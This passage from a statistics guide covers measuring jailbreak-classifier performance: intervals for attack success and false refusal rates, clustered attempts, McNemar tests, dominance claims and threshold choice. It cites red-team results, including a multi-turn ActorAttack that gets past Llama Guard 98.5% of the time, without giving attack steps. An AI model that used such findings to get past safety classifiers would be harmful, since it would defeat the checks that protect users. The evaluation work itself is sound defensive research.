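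The Wilson interval covers the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but its coverage is lower for some very low rates. Suppose a classifier's true ASR is 0.035%. A test with 500 attacks has a 16% chance of at least one success. The Wilson interval for one success starts just above 0.035%, so it misses the true rate, and its coverage is only 84%. The exact interval for one success starts at 0.005% and includes the true rate. The exact interval is better when the test has only a handful of events, or when a safety claim depends on coverage of at least 95%.

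### Zero counts

Suppose none of the 500 attacks succeed against some classifier. If its true ASR is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%$$

This is a *one-sided* 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided exact interval allows only 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit is higher, at 0.74%. A chart should be labeled with the type it uses.

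The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the one-sided bound. For small $p$, $(1-p)^n$ is about $e^{-np}$, which equals 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. It gives 0.6% for 500 attacks and 0.06% for 5,000. To support a claim that the ASR is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes.

The Wilson formula is a poor substitute here. Its one-sided 95% bound for 0 of 500 is 0.54%, but a classifier with a true ASR of 0.55% would get through 500 attacks without a failure 6.3% of the time, more often than the 5% the bound allows.

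The same calculation works for a perfect score. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) uses it for defenses that take a vote over several altered copies of a prompt. If all $N$ copies agree, the lower end of the two-sided exact 95% interval is $0.025^{1/N}$, which is above one half only for six or more copies. By the same formula, a classifier that blocks five attacks out of five could have a true block rate of 48%.

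#### Why the bootstrap fails

The *bootstrap* estimates sampling error by reusing the test data. An evaluator draws 500 results at random from the 500 in the test, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator computes the rate in this sample, then repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The range covering the middle 95% of these rates is the 95% confidence interval.

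If the test contains no successes, the new samples contain none either, so all 10,000 rates are zero and the interval has zero width. *Cortex* warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty. The bootstrap can only resample outcomes that occurred, so it gives no information about successes that the test was too small to find.

#### Two detectors with almost no refusals

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) report counts of this kind in *HE-Guardrail*. They ran three detectors on encrypted prompts, which the company running the model cannot read. Llama Guard is a separate classifier model, while JBShield and GradSafe use signals from inside the protected model. The table gives each detector's refusals on 1,000 benign prompts from OR-Bench, with exact intervals, and leaves out refusals by the protected model.

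| Detector | Refusals (of 1,000) | FRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| GradSafe | 2 | 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| Llama Guard | 22 | 2.2% | 1.4% to 3.3% |

The test clearly separates Llama Guard from the other two, but it doesn't show which of those two has the lower FRR. JBShield's true FRR could be 0.3% and GradSafe's 0.1%. JBShield's measured FRR was zero in this test, but it refused one of another 805 benign prompts from a set of general instructions.

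JBShield's low FRR also doesn't show that it is a good detector. With no detector, the ASR averaged 11.0% over six attack families. JBShield left the ASR unchanged in every family, while Llama Guard cut the average to 7.1%. Adding JBShield led to one more refusal over all 1,805 benign prompts, so on the measured rates, using no detector dominates using JBShield.

### A region for both rates

An operating point has two uncertain rates, and a claim about the point requires both to be right. Drawing a 95% interval in each direction gives a rectangle. Hsu and Lieli (2021), in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, point out that at a fixed threshold the two sampling errors are independent, because the rates come from separate sets of cases. The chance that both intervals cover their true rates is therefore

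$$0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$$

A 97.5% interval for each rate gives a rectangle that covers both rates with probability $0.975^2$, or about 95%. The Wilson formula then uses 2.24 instead of 1.96. The rectangle for A2 covers ASRs from 2.5% to 6.5% and FRRs from 0.73% to 1.37%. The rectangle for C covers ASRs from 3.7% to 8.4% and FRRs from 0.90% to 1.60%. A2 dominates C on the measured rates, but their rectangles overlap over a large area.

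This independence requires a fixed classifier and threshold. If a developer trained the classifier or chose its threshold on the test prompts, both rates depend on that choice, and the usual intervals can be badly wrong. Hsu and Lieli derive corrections for classifiers with a simple statistical form. For a large neural network, testing on new prompts is more practical.

### Repeated attempts and other clusters

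The formulas so far assume independent trials. Suppose testers make five attempts on each of 100 goals. This gives 500 results, but some goals are much easier to reach than others, so the five attempts at one goal tend to succeed or fail together. A second attempt at the same goal therefore provides less information than an attempt at a new one.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard measure of this loss, the *design effect*, which comes from survey research. It is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with independent trials. For clusters of $m$ results each,

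$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if all goals are equally hard and 1 if every goal either always or never succeeds. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With five attempts per goal and $\rho$ at 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the 500 results are equivalent to about 167 independent ones.

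The table shows what this does to a measured rate of 4%, using the Wilson formula with the effective sample size.

| $\rho$ | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 357 | 2.4% to 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 167 | 1.9% to 8.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only an approximation. It also shows that a weak correlation can matter a great deal in large clusters. With 25 results per cluster and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 attack prompts built from 20 templates could provide only as much information as about 147 independent prompts.

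As the number of attempts per goal, $m$, grows, each goal's contribution approaches $1/\rho$ independent results, which is 2 when $\rho$ is 0.5, so more attempts soon stop helping. At that correlation, fifty attempts on each of 100 goals would give 5,000 results, equivalent to only about 196 independent ones. The same limit applies to repeated verdicts from a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's repeated ratings of the same item, which made ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Testers with a fixed budget who want to know the average success rate per attempt should therefore spend it on more goals.

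#### Resampling whole goals

The simplest remedy is to bootstrap goals instead of attempts. The evaluator draws 100 goals with replacement, takes all five results for each goal drawn, and computes the rate. This keeps the correlation within each goal, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate $\rho$. *ShallowDefend* (2026) resamples whole behaviors in this way for its average safety score and uses Wilson intervals for over-refusal, where it counts each prompt once.

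A formula can do the same job. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the *clustered standard error*, which in large samples is approximately

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

where $n$ is the total number of attempts and $D_c$ is the number of successes in cluster $c$ minus the number expected there at the overall rate. The sum is large when results in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, because their deviations then add up instead of canceling. If 4 of 100 goals succeed on all five attempts and the rest always fail, the standard error rises from 0.88 to 1.96 percentage points, exactly what 100 independent trials would give.

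Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors and cluster bootstrap intervals are too small when there are few clusters, and that many benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources. For example, resampling six attack families gives a poor idea of how much a seventh might differ.

Zero counts need separate treatment here too. If all five attempts on each of 100 goals fail, $\rho$ cannot be estimated, and the bootstrap interval again has zero width. The cautious upper bound treats the test as 100 trials rather than 500, which gives about 3% instead of 0.6%.

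If the ASR counts a goal as reached when any of its attempts succeeds, the goal is already the unit, and $n$ is 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published test that mixed the two units. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 prompts. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences, because the testers did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

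#### Counting prompts and seeds

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) study how much the ASR changes when testers repeat an attack. They ran each attack with five random seeds per prompt and computed Wilson intervals, taking $n$ as the number of prompt-seed pairs, which they give as 5,000 (1,000 prompts times 5 seeds). For an ASR of 50%, this gives an interval of about ±1.4 points. But the five runs on each prompt form a cluster. If the correlation $\rho$ between runs in a cluster were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 1,667 and the interval ±2.4 points.

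A larger problem is that the paper elsewhere attributes a wide spread between seeds partly to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". Ten prompts and five seeds make only 50 pairs. At an ASR of 50%, the Wilson interval for 50 independent pairs is 37% to 63%, and with $\rho$ at 0.5 it is 28% to 72%. Readers need to know how many prompts are behind each result to use its error bar. The formula in the paper's appendix also makes the half-width too small by a factor of $1+z^2/n$. This is negligible with 5,000 pairs, but it would make the interval 7% too narrow with 50.

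### Bands around a curve

Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, distinguish between inference at a threshold chosen in advance and inference over a range of thresholds. A *pointwise* band on a trade-off curve joins separate 95% intervals and suits an operator who fixed the threshold before seeing the results. A *simultaneous* band covers the whole true curve over a stated range in 95% of repeated tests, so it suits anyone who wants to choose which part of the curve to make claims about after seeing the results.

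Pointwise bands are too narrow to cover the whole curve at once. If ten points on a curve had independent errors, their 95% intervals would all cover the true values only about 60% of the time. Neighboring points share most of their prompts, so the real figure is higher, but still below 95%.

It also matters whether the band describes the ASR at a fixed threshold or at a fixed FRR. At A2's threshold, the ASR has only its own sampling error. At an FRR of exactly 1%, the threshold is itself an estimate, because it depends on the scores of the benign prompts in the test. If $s$ is the steepness of the curve, the standard error in large samples is about

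$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n_{\text{attack}}} + s^2\,\frac{\text{FRR}(1-\text{FRR})}{n_{\text{benign}}}}$$

If the ASR near A2 falls by 5 points for each extra point of FRR, the standard error is 1.12 points instead of 0.88. A larger benign set can therefore narrow the ASR band where the curve is steep.

Hsu and Lieli give a procedure for simultaneous bands. Adapted to a curve of ASR against FRR, with resampling in place of their random weights, the steps are:

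1. Choose a range of FRRs, such as 0.5% to 3%, and a grid of values within it. Read the ASR at each value from the measured curve.
2. Draw a new set of attack goals and, separately, a new set of benign prompts, both with replacement. Keep all the attempts at a goal together.
3. Repeat the threshold sweep on the new sets and record the ASR at each grid value. Do steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
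4. At each grid value, compute the standard deviation of the resampled ASRs. Replace very small values with a fixed minimum, to avoid dividing by almost zero in the next step.
5. For each resampled curve, find the largest distance from the measured curve anywhere on the grid, in units of the standard deviation at that value.
6. Take the 95th percentile of these largest distances and call it $c$. The band is the measured ASR plus or minus $c$ standard deviations at every grid value.

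A pointwise band would use about 1.96 in place of $c$. For ten independent points, $c$ would be about 2.8. For a real curve, $c$ usually falls between these two values, depending on the range.

The method is least reliable at the ends of the curve. At an FRR of 0.1%, the five highest-scoring of 5,000 benign prompts determine the threshold. At the other end, where few attacks succeed, the bootstrap has the problem of zero counts. Li and Yu limit their simultaneous bands to the interior of the curve and develop a separate method for the extreme tail. Zheng, Yang and Song (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Classification Performance*, warn more generally that bootstrap bands often lack theoretical guarantees and tend to be too narrow for poor classifiers.

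If only a few thresholds matter and the operator chooses them in advance, a simpler method is to compute an exact confidence interval for the ASR at each one. With five thresholds, the 99% intervals will all contain their true rates at least 95% of the time, regardless of how the errors at different thresholds are related. This method needs no bootstrap and works for zero counts, so it is probably the safer choice for the low-FRR settings that most operators want.

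### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval measures how far a result could move if the testers drew more prompts of the same kind and judged them in the same way. A larger test narrows the interval but doesn't correct a biased judge. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested jailbreak methods, some with reported ASRs above 90%. With a specific scoring guide for each question, the best method reached only about 30%. The paper also changed the questions and gave partial credit, so the judge may not explain the whole drop. But a 95% interval around 90% on 200 questions would run from 85% to 93%, so sampling error is too small to explain a drop to 30%.

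A judge's settings can have a similar effect. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row. When they raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 1, making its verdicts more random, one attack's ASR fell from 86% to 32%. Correcting for the judge's known error rates can remove some of this bias.

The benign prompts can also differ from those an operator receives. Llama Guard refused 1.83% of Min and colleagues' 1,805 benign prompts, with an exact interval of 1.3% to 2.6%. That interval applies to a mixture of 45% general instructions and 55% prompts designed to provoke false refusals, which no operator is likely to receive. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how models respond in a single scenario, acknowledges this limit, stating that its intervals describe variation within that scenario and do not support conclusions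 about others.

Attacks left out of a test can cause the largest error. GCG attacks add a computer-generated string to a harmful request. Llama Guard let through 3 of Min and colleagues' 100 GCG prompts, a miss rate of 3% with a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 8.5%. Testing ten thousand more GCG prompts would have made the interval much narrower, but it would not have revealed that Llama Guard also let through 98.5% of the conversations from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages.

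## Testing whether one classifier really dominates another

A2 has lower measured attack success and false refusal rates than C, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap for both rates. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant.

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. Suppose two independent rates have the same standard error $s$. Each interval extends $1.96s$ from its rate, so the intervals overlap until the rates are $3.92s$ apart. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{s^2+s^2} \approx 1.41s$, so a difference of $2.77s$ is significant at the 5% level. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warn against reading overlap as "no difference". They plot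 83.4% intervals, which just touch when a difference reaches that level, but they prefer to compute an interval for the difference itself.

The other reason is that both classifiers were tested on the same prompts. An attack that gets past A2 often gets past C as well, so an unusually hard set of attacks raises both rates, and much of that increase cancels out in the difference. In this example, 14 attacks got past both classifiers, which gives a correlation of about 0.57 between their results. The standard error of the 1.6-point difference is therefore 0.89 points, compared with 1.35 if each classifier had been tested on a separate set of attacks.

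### The exact McNemar test

McNemar's test is the standard paired comparison for yes-or-no results. It starts from a table of how the two classifiers did on each attack:

| | Beats C | Fails against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats A2 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Fails against A2 | 14 | 466 | 480 |
| Total | 28 | 472 | 500 |

The test uses only the 20 attacks on which the classifiers disagree. If the true ASRs were equal, an attack that beats only one classifier would be equally likely to beat either, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number that beat only A2 and $c$ the number that beat only C. The *one-sided p-value* is the chance of a split at least this favorable to A2 if the two were equally good:

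$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{b+c}{i}$$

With $b=6$ and $c=14$, this gives $p = 0.058$, just above the usual 5% level. On the benign prompts, A2 alone refuses 20 and C alone refuses 30, so $p$ is 0.10. A two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, doubles both $p$-values.

Five or fewer disagreements cannot reach significance at the 5% level in the two-sided exact test, however many prompts there are. Even if all five go in the same direction, the p-value is $2/2^5$, or 6.25%. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. It used 45 pairs of scenarios for each comparison to test whether AI agents carry out authorized requests and refuse unauthorized ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a model resisted both versions of an attack on all 100 prompts, which left no disagreements to test.

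The exact test is also somewhat too strict. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This gives p-values of 0.039 for the attacks and 0.080 for the benign prompts. A2's lead on attacks is therefore significant under the mid-p test but not under the exact test, so testers need to choose between them before they see the results.

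#### When only the totals are available

Published tables seldom list which attacks got past each classifier, but the totals limit what the p-value could be. *Conf-Guard* (2026) compares a new detector for multi-turn jailbreaks with the classifier it builds on, Llama Guard 3. Its percentages imply 89 attacks. The p-value is smallest if the two classifiers disagreed on as few attacks as the totals allow, and largest if they disagreed on as many as possible.

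| FRR | Successes against Conf-Guard | Successes against Llama Guard 3 | Possible one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 88 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| 5% | 67 | 71 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| 10% | 60 | 66 | 0.02 to 0.24 |

At an FRR of 1%, Conf-Guard's lead is significant however the two classifiers' results are paired across attacks. At 5%, it cannot be significant in the exact test. At 10%, the difference might be significant even though the published intervals overlap heavily (57% to 77% and 65% to 83%), but confirming this would require the results for each attack. All these p-values treat the thresholds as fixed, although the researchers estimated them from benign prompts.

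#### Several attacks on one goal

The coin-toss argument assumes that the disagreements are independent. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026), a study of detecting photos that blend two faces, used three attacks for each of 40 people. One detector prompt did better than another on 15 attacks and worse on none, but those 15 attacks involved only 13 people. Counting people instead of attacks raises the two-sided p-value from 0.00006 to 0.0002. This doesn't matter in practice here, but it could if the result were closer. The study's main analysis resamples by person, keeping each person's attacks together, with McNemar's test as a supplement. The equivalent for safety classifiers is to compare one result per attack goal or resample by goal.

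### Better on both rates

The claim that A2 is better than C on both rates requires both tests to be significant, which is called the *intersection-union rule*. The p-value for the combined claim is the larger of the two, here 0.10, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. C may well be worse than A2, but this test doesn't show it.

The rule needs no correction for running two tests. If the claim is false, A2 is no better than C on at least one of the rates. The test for that rate has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake, so the chance that both tests pass is also at most 5%.

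Multiplying the p-values would give 0.006, which is roughly the chance of two results this favorable if A2 and C were equal on both rates. This doesn't test dominance, because A2 would also fail to dominate C if it were much better on attacks and slightly worse on refusals. The attack test would then pass almost every time, and only the refusal test could prevent a false claim of dominance.

Khosravi, Raß and Teich (2019), in *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization*, discuss methods that multiply the probabilities of being better on each measure to get the probability of dominance. They warn that this works only if the measures are statistically independent, which holds here because attacks and benign prompts are separate samples. If every split of the disagreements was equally plausible beforehand, A2 has about a 96% probability of being better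 than C on attacks and 92% on refusals, so the probability that it dominates C is about 88%. An operator who has to choose today should pick A2, but someone publishing a claim that A2 dominates C should collect more data first.

Testing each rate separately also reveals losses that a combined score can hide. Siu and colleagues' main score counts a pair of scenarios as passed only if the agent carries out the authorized request and refuses the unauthorized one. In one set of scenarios, giving the model Qwen 3.6 Plus a list of permitted actions raised this score by 47 percentage points. But the share of authorized requests the model carried out fell by 16 points, as eight scenarios got worse and one got better (two-sided p = 0.039).

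### Better on one rate, no worse on the other

An operator can often settle for a weaker claim, that A2 is better on one rate and no worse than a stated margin on the other. The test for "no worse" passes only if the data rule out a difference as large as the margin. For the FRR, with $b=20$, $c=30$ and $n=5{,}000$, the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for A2's rate minus C's is approximately

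$$\frac{(b-c) + 1.645\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{-10+11.6}{5{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

A2's true FRR could therefore be slightly higher than C's, but probably by no more than 0.03 percentage points. If the operator had set a margin of 0.1 points, or one extra refusal per thousand benign requests, A2 would pass.

The data must also support the other half of the claim, that A2 stops more attacks. This difference is significant under the mid-p test (p = 0.039) but not under the exact test (p = 0.058).

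The operator has to fix the margin before the test, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin that they satisfy. The operator also has to decide in advance which rate the classifier must improve. An operator who would accept an improvement on either rate has two chances of a false success, and should run each test for an improvement at a 2.5% significance level instead of 5%.

Margins can also add up. If each new classifier may refuse 0.1 points more than the one it replaces, ten replacements could raise the refusal rate by a full point without any of them failing the test. Comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference prevents this.

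### How many prompts a comparison needs

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If each classifier faces its own attacks, a two-sided test at 5% has 80% power when the number of attacks per classifier is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

By this calculation, distinguishing 4.0% from 5.6% requires about 2,800 attacks. Running both classifiers on the same attacks reduces that to about 1,200 if they disagree on 4% of them, as A2 and C did.

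Comparing false refusal rates takes far more prompts because the rates are lower and the differences are smaller. Distinguishing 1.0% from 1.2% takes about 43,000 benign prompts per classifier if each is tested on different prompts, or about 20,000 if both are tested on the same prompts and disagree on 1% of them. The 5,000 prompts in the example were probably too few to detect a difference.

Showing dominance takes even more prompts because both tests must pass. If each test has 80% power, both pass only 64% of the time. For an 80% chance that both pass, each test needs about 90% power, which takes roughly a third more prompts.

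The 500 attacks in the example were also too few. If 70% of disagreements really favored A2, a one-sided exact test on 20 disagreements would detect the difference at the 5% level only about 42% of the time.

### A rise that was "not significant"

Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none. For example, Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, and Anthropic wrote in its post on the work that the classifiers "did not substantially increase" refusals.

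Suppose the model alone refused 75 conversations (1.5%) and the protected system refused 94. If these were two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a fall of 0.13 percentage points to a rise of 0.89. The upper end would mean almost nine more refusals per thousand conversations, so the rise may not be negligible.

A paired test might well have found the rise significant. A classifier can block an answer, but it cannot make the model answer something it would have refused. If both systems used the same model answers, all 19 disagreements would therefore be in one direction, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.000004 and a 95% interval for the rise of 0.23 to 0.59 points. If the model wrote new answers for the second run, some refusals could have disappeared by chance, but the result would become non-significant only if about 33 disappeared and 52 new ones appeared.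 The post describes error bars calculated separately for each system, so its verdict of non-significance probably ignores the pairing.

A claim that the classifiers add almost no refusals needs a margin. When setting their thresholds, Sharma and colleagues allowed refusals to rise by up to 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. With the same margin on the 5,000 conversations, the claim would fail under either analysis, because both intervals extend above 0.5.

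Cunningham and colleagues give the older system's refusal rate as 0.38% and compare it with 0.05% for their production-grade system. But the 0.38% was originally reported as an increase in refusals, so it leaves out conversations that the model would have refused anyway. The older classifiers probably flagged more than 0.38% of conversations. The two systems also enforced different policies on different traffic.

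Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new design's rate of 0.050% is about a third lower than that, but almost 90% lower than 0.38%. The one-third reduction is probably the better guide to what the new design achieved, because both systems in that comparison come from the same paper and covered the same kinds of weapons.

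### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

In the same paper's comparison of four systems, the frontier consists of the two-stage cascade and the production-grade system, but the vulnerability rates are based on very few events. The table shows these rates per million queries, with exact 95% intervals for a *Poisson* count, the usual model for rare events over many trials.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval | Refusal rate |
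|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

McNemar's test does not apply, because red teamers attacked each system separately. A *conditional test* takes the total number of vulnerabilities in two systems as given and asks how they should divide if the true rates were equal. The last-generation and production-grade systems have 14 between them, and the production-grade system received 22% of their combined queries. Each vulnerability would then have a 22% chance of being in that system. The chance that it has at most one of the 14 is

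$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

The production-grade system's lead over the last generation is therefore not significant, and neither is its lead over the cascade ($p \approx 0.5$). Comparing the last generation with the cascade gives a p-value of 0.11, and comparing it with the exchange classifier gives 0.25. The last generation is worse than all three newer systems on both measured error rates, but the vulnerability counts do not confirm that any one of them dominates it. Distinguishing vulnerability rates of 18.7 and 5.1 per million queries with 80% power would take about a million queries per system.

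The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and comparing them with the last generation gives a p-value of about 0.045. This is the best statistical evidence in the table that the newer designs are harder to attack, but it is weak because the decision to pool the three systems came after the counts were known.

The refusal rates are probably more reliable. About 340,000 requests per system would be enough to distinguish 0.050% from 0.036%, and production traffic is likely much larger. Distinguishing the exchange classifier's 0.038% from the cascade's 0.036% would take about 14 million requests per system. But the systems ran at different times, so a change in what users asked could also explain small differences.

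The vulnerability rates are harder to compare than the intervals suggest because the red-teaming changed. For the two most recent systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight target questions, gave red teamers sample questions with grading guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes could have helped red teamers find more vulnerabilities. But they also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions and stopped charging queries against a credit allowance, which could have lowered the number of vulnerabilities reported per query. The net effect could have been to raise or lower the measured rates.

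The counts have other weaknesses. One skilled red teamer may find several related vulnerabilities, which would make the Poisson intervals too narrow. The query totals include only users for whom the classifier refused more than 5% of queries, so the totals depend partly on the classifier under test. Experts working outside the reward program found attacks on the cascade that worked across the target questions, although no single attack in the program did.

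### Many comparisons at once

Wu and colleagues tested 18 classifiers, which makes 153 pairs. If all 18 had the same true miss rate, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about eight "significant" differences on average.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 153 tests, each p-value must be below about 0.0003. In a two-sided McNemar test, this requires at least 13 disagreements, and if there are only 13, they must all be in the same direction. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/153, the next smallest with 0.05/152, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the comparisons share prompts.

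Each pair of classifiers allows two dominance claims, since either one might dominate the other. The p-value for each claim is the larger of its two one-sided p-values, and Holm's method then adjusts the p-values for all 306 claims.

Siu and colleagues report 90 tests of their main score. After a Bonferroni correction, a result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 19 improvements and no losses would easily remain significant, but one for GPT-5.4 with eight improvements and one loss (p = 0.039) would not.

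Testing fewer pairs is often better than correcting for many. An operator who already runs one of the 18 classifiers mainly needs to know whether any of the other 17 is better. That takes 17 comparisons, which raises the Bonferroni limit to about 0.003. Longjohn and colleagues similarly apply the correction only to the top few models, where it reduces statistical power only slightly.

### How often a point stays on the frontier

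An evaluator can check how stable the whole frontier is, which pairwise tests do not show, by bootstrapping the prompts, recomputing the frontier on each resample, and recording which points are on it. Every classifier must be scored on the same resampled prompts to preserve the pairing.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, did this for methods that shorten the reasoning of language models. Their frontiers compare benchmark score with average reasoning length instead of ASR with FRR, but the procedure is the same. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the frontier for one model family consisted of the unmodified model and the TokenSkip method. Across 10,000 resamples, the unmodified model was on the frontier 91.2% of the time and TokenSkip 99.8%, but the frontier consisted of exactly these two only 30.8% of the time.

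The frontier probably changes across resamples because two excluded methods each nearly matched TokenSkip on one measure. TokenSkip scored 65.3% with an average of 500 tokens. One of the excluded methods scored 65.0%, about one request lower, with 648 tokens, and it joins the frontier whenever a resample puts its score above TokenSkip's. The other scored much lower but averaged 505 tokens, and it joins whenever a resample makes it the shortest. The resamples give good support for including the two original members but not for excluding these two. On the most stable of the four benchmarks, the whole frontier recurred in 95.3% of resamples.

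In the invented example, A2 would dominate C in about 90% of resamples. This frequency is a useful description, but it should not replace the tests because it does not limit the rate of false dominance claims. Also, if no attacks on a classifier succeeded in the test, no other classifier can have a lower ASR in any resample, however small the test was.

### The optimism of picking the best

Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations that all have a true ASR of 5%, each on its own set of 500 attacks. By chance alone, the best will probably have a measured ASR of a little over 3%. The developer picks that configuration and reports 3%, but its ASR on new attacks will be about 5%. If all 20 are tested on the same attacks, they share much of the luck, so the effect is smaller but does not disappear.

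Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured a similar effect. They stopped reasoning models at many points, sampled answers at each, and compared the most accurate stopping point with the end of the reasoning. With 4 answers per point, the best point appeared to be 11.07 percentage points more accurate than the end. With 16 answers, the gap fell to 9.03 points because the accuracy estimates were less noisy, so picking the highest one overstated the gain less. Some of the remaining gap may also be noise.

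Their confidence interval for the gap, 8.36 to 9.72 points, does not account for this because it comes from resampling the questions and the reasoning while holding the measured accuracy at each stopping point fixed. With 8 answers per point, the gap would have been 9.87 points, which is outside the interval. An ordinary confidence interval around the best of many results can therefore be narrow and still be centered on the wrong value.

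Tuning on the test data causes the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from each pair of classifiers and chose the weight that minimized the ASR on the test set, so the reported ASRs are somewhat too low. The bias is probably small for their best combination, because it has only one adjustable weight, the test set had about 7,000 exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well. They also had red teamers make new attacks on the final system. The bias could be much larger if a developer tuned dozens of settings on a few hundred attacks.

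Every measured frontier involves some selection of this kind, because a point with lucky results is more likely to be on it. In *Blind, Not Weak*, WildGuard's frontier point had a higher ASR in both repeat runs, as expected from selection, although two repeats are weak evidence.

If a developer picked A2 from all of A's thresholds because it compared well with C, the p-values of 0.058 and 0.10 are too low. The developer should instead pick the threshold on one part of the data and run McNemar's tests on the rest. All attempts at the same goal must go into the same part, just as Guan and colleagues kept all the reasoning samples for a question together. Splitting 500 attacks in half would leave about 10 disagreements for the final test, and at least 9 of them would have to favor A2 to reach the 5% level. With a set that small, collecting new attacks for the final comparison is usually better.

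## Choosing and checking an operating threshold

The frontier usually leaves several operating points to choose from. One way to choose is to assign a numerical harm to each kind of error and take the point with the lowest expected harm. The other is to set a maximum false refusal rate and take the point with the lowest ASR within that limit.

### Minimizing expected cost

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a successful attack and $c_{\text{refusal}}$ the cost of refusing a harmless request. The expected cost per request is

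$$\pi \times c_{\text{miss}} \times \text{ASR} + (1-\pi) \times c_{\text{refusal}} \times \text{FRR}$$

The choice depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false refusal, so each miss can be counted as a fixed number of false refusals. In the invented example, suppose $\pi$ is 0.1%, so that 100,000 requests contain 100 attacks. The last two columns show the total harm, measured in false refusals, for two values of that number.

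| Point | Successful attacks | False refusals | Cost if a miss = 200 | Cost if a miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 9.0 | 200 | 2,000 | 9,200 |
| B2 | 6.0 | 799 | 1,999 | 6,799 |
| A2 | 4.0 | 999 | 1,799 | 4,999 |
| B1 | 2.6 | 1,998 | 2,518 | 4,598 |
| A1 | 2.0 | 2,997 | 3,397 | 4,997 |

A2 performs best if a missed attack counts as much as 200 false refusals, and B1 performs best if it counts as much as 1,000. B1's lead is small and depends on a count of 13 successful attacks in 500. Two more would have put the weighted scores of B1, A1 and A2 within two false refusals of each other.

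The same result can be read off a chart. Moving from one point to another leaves the cost unchanged if

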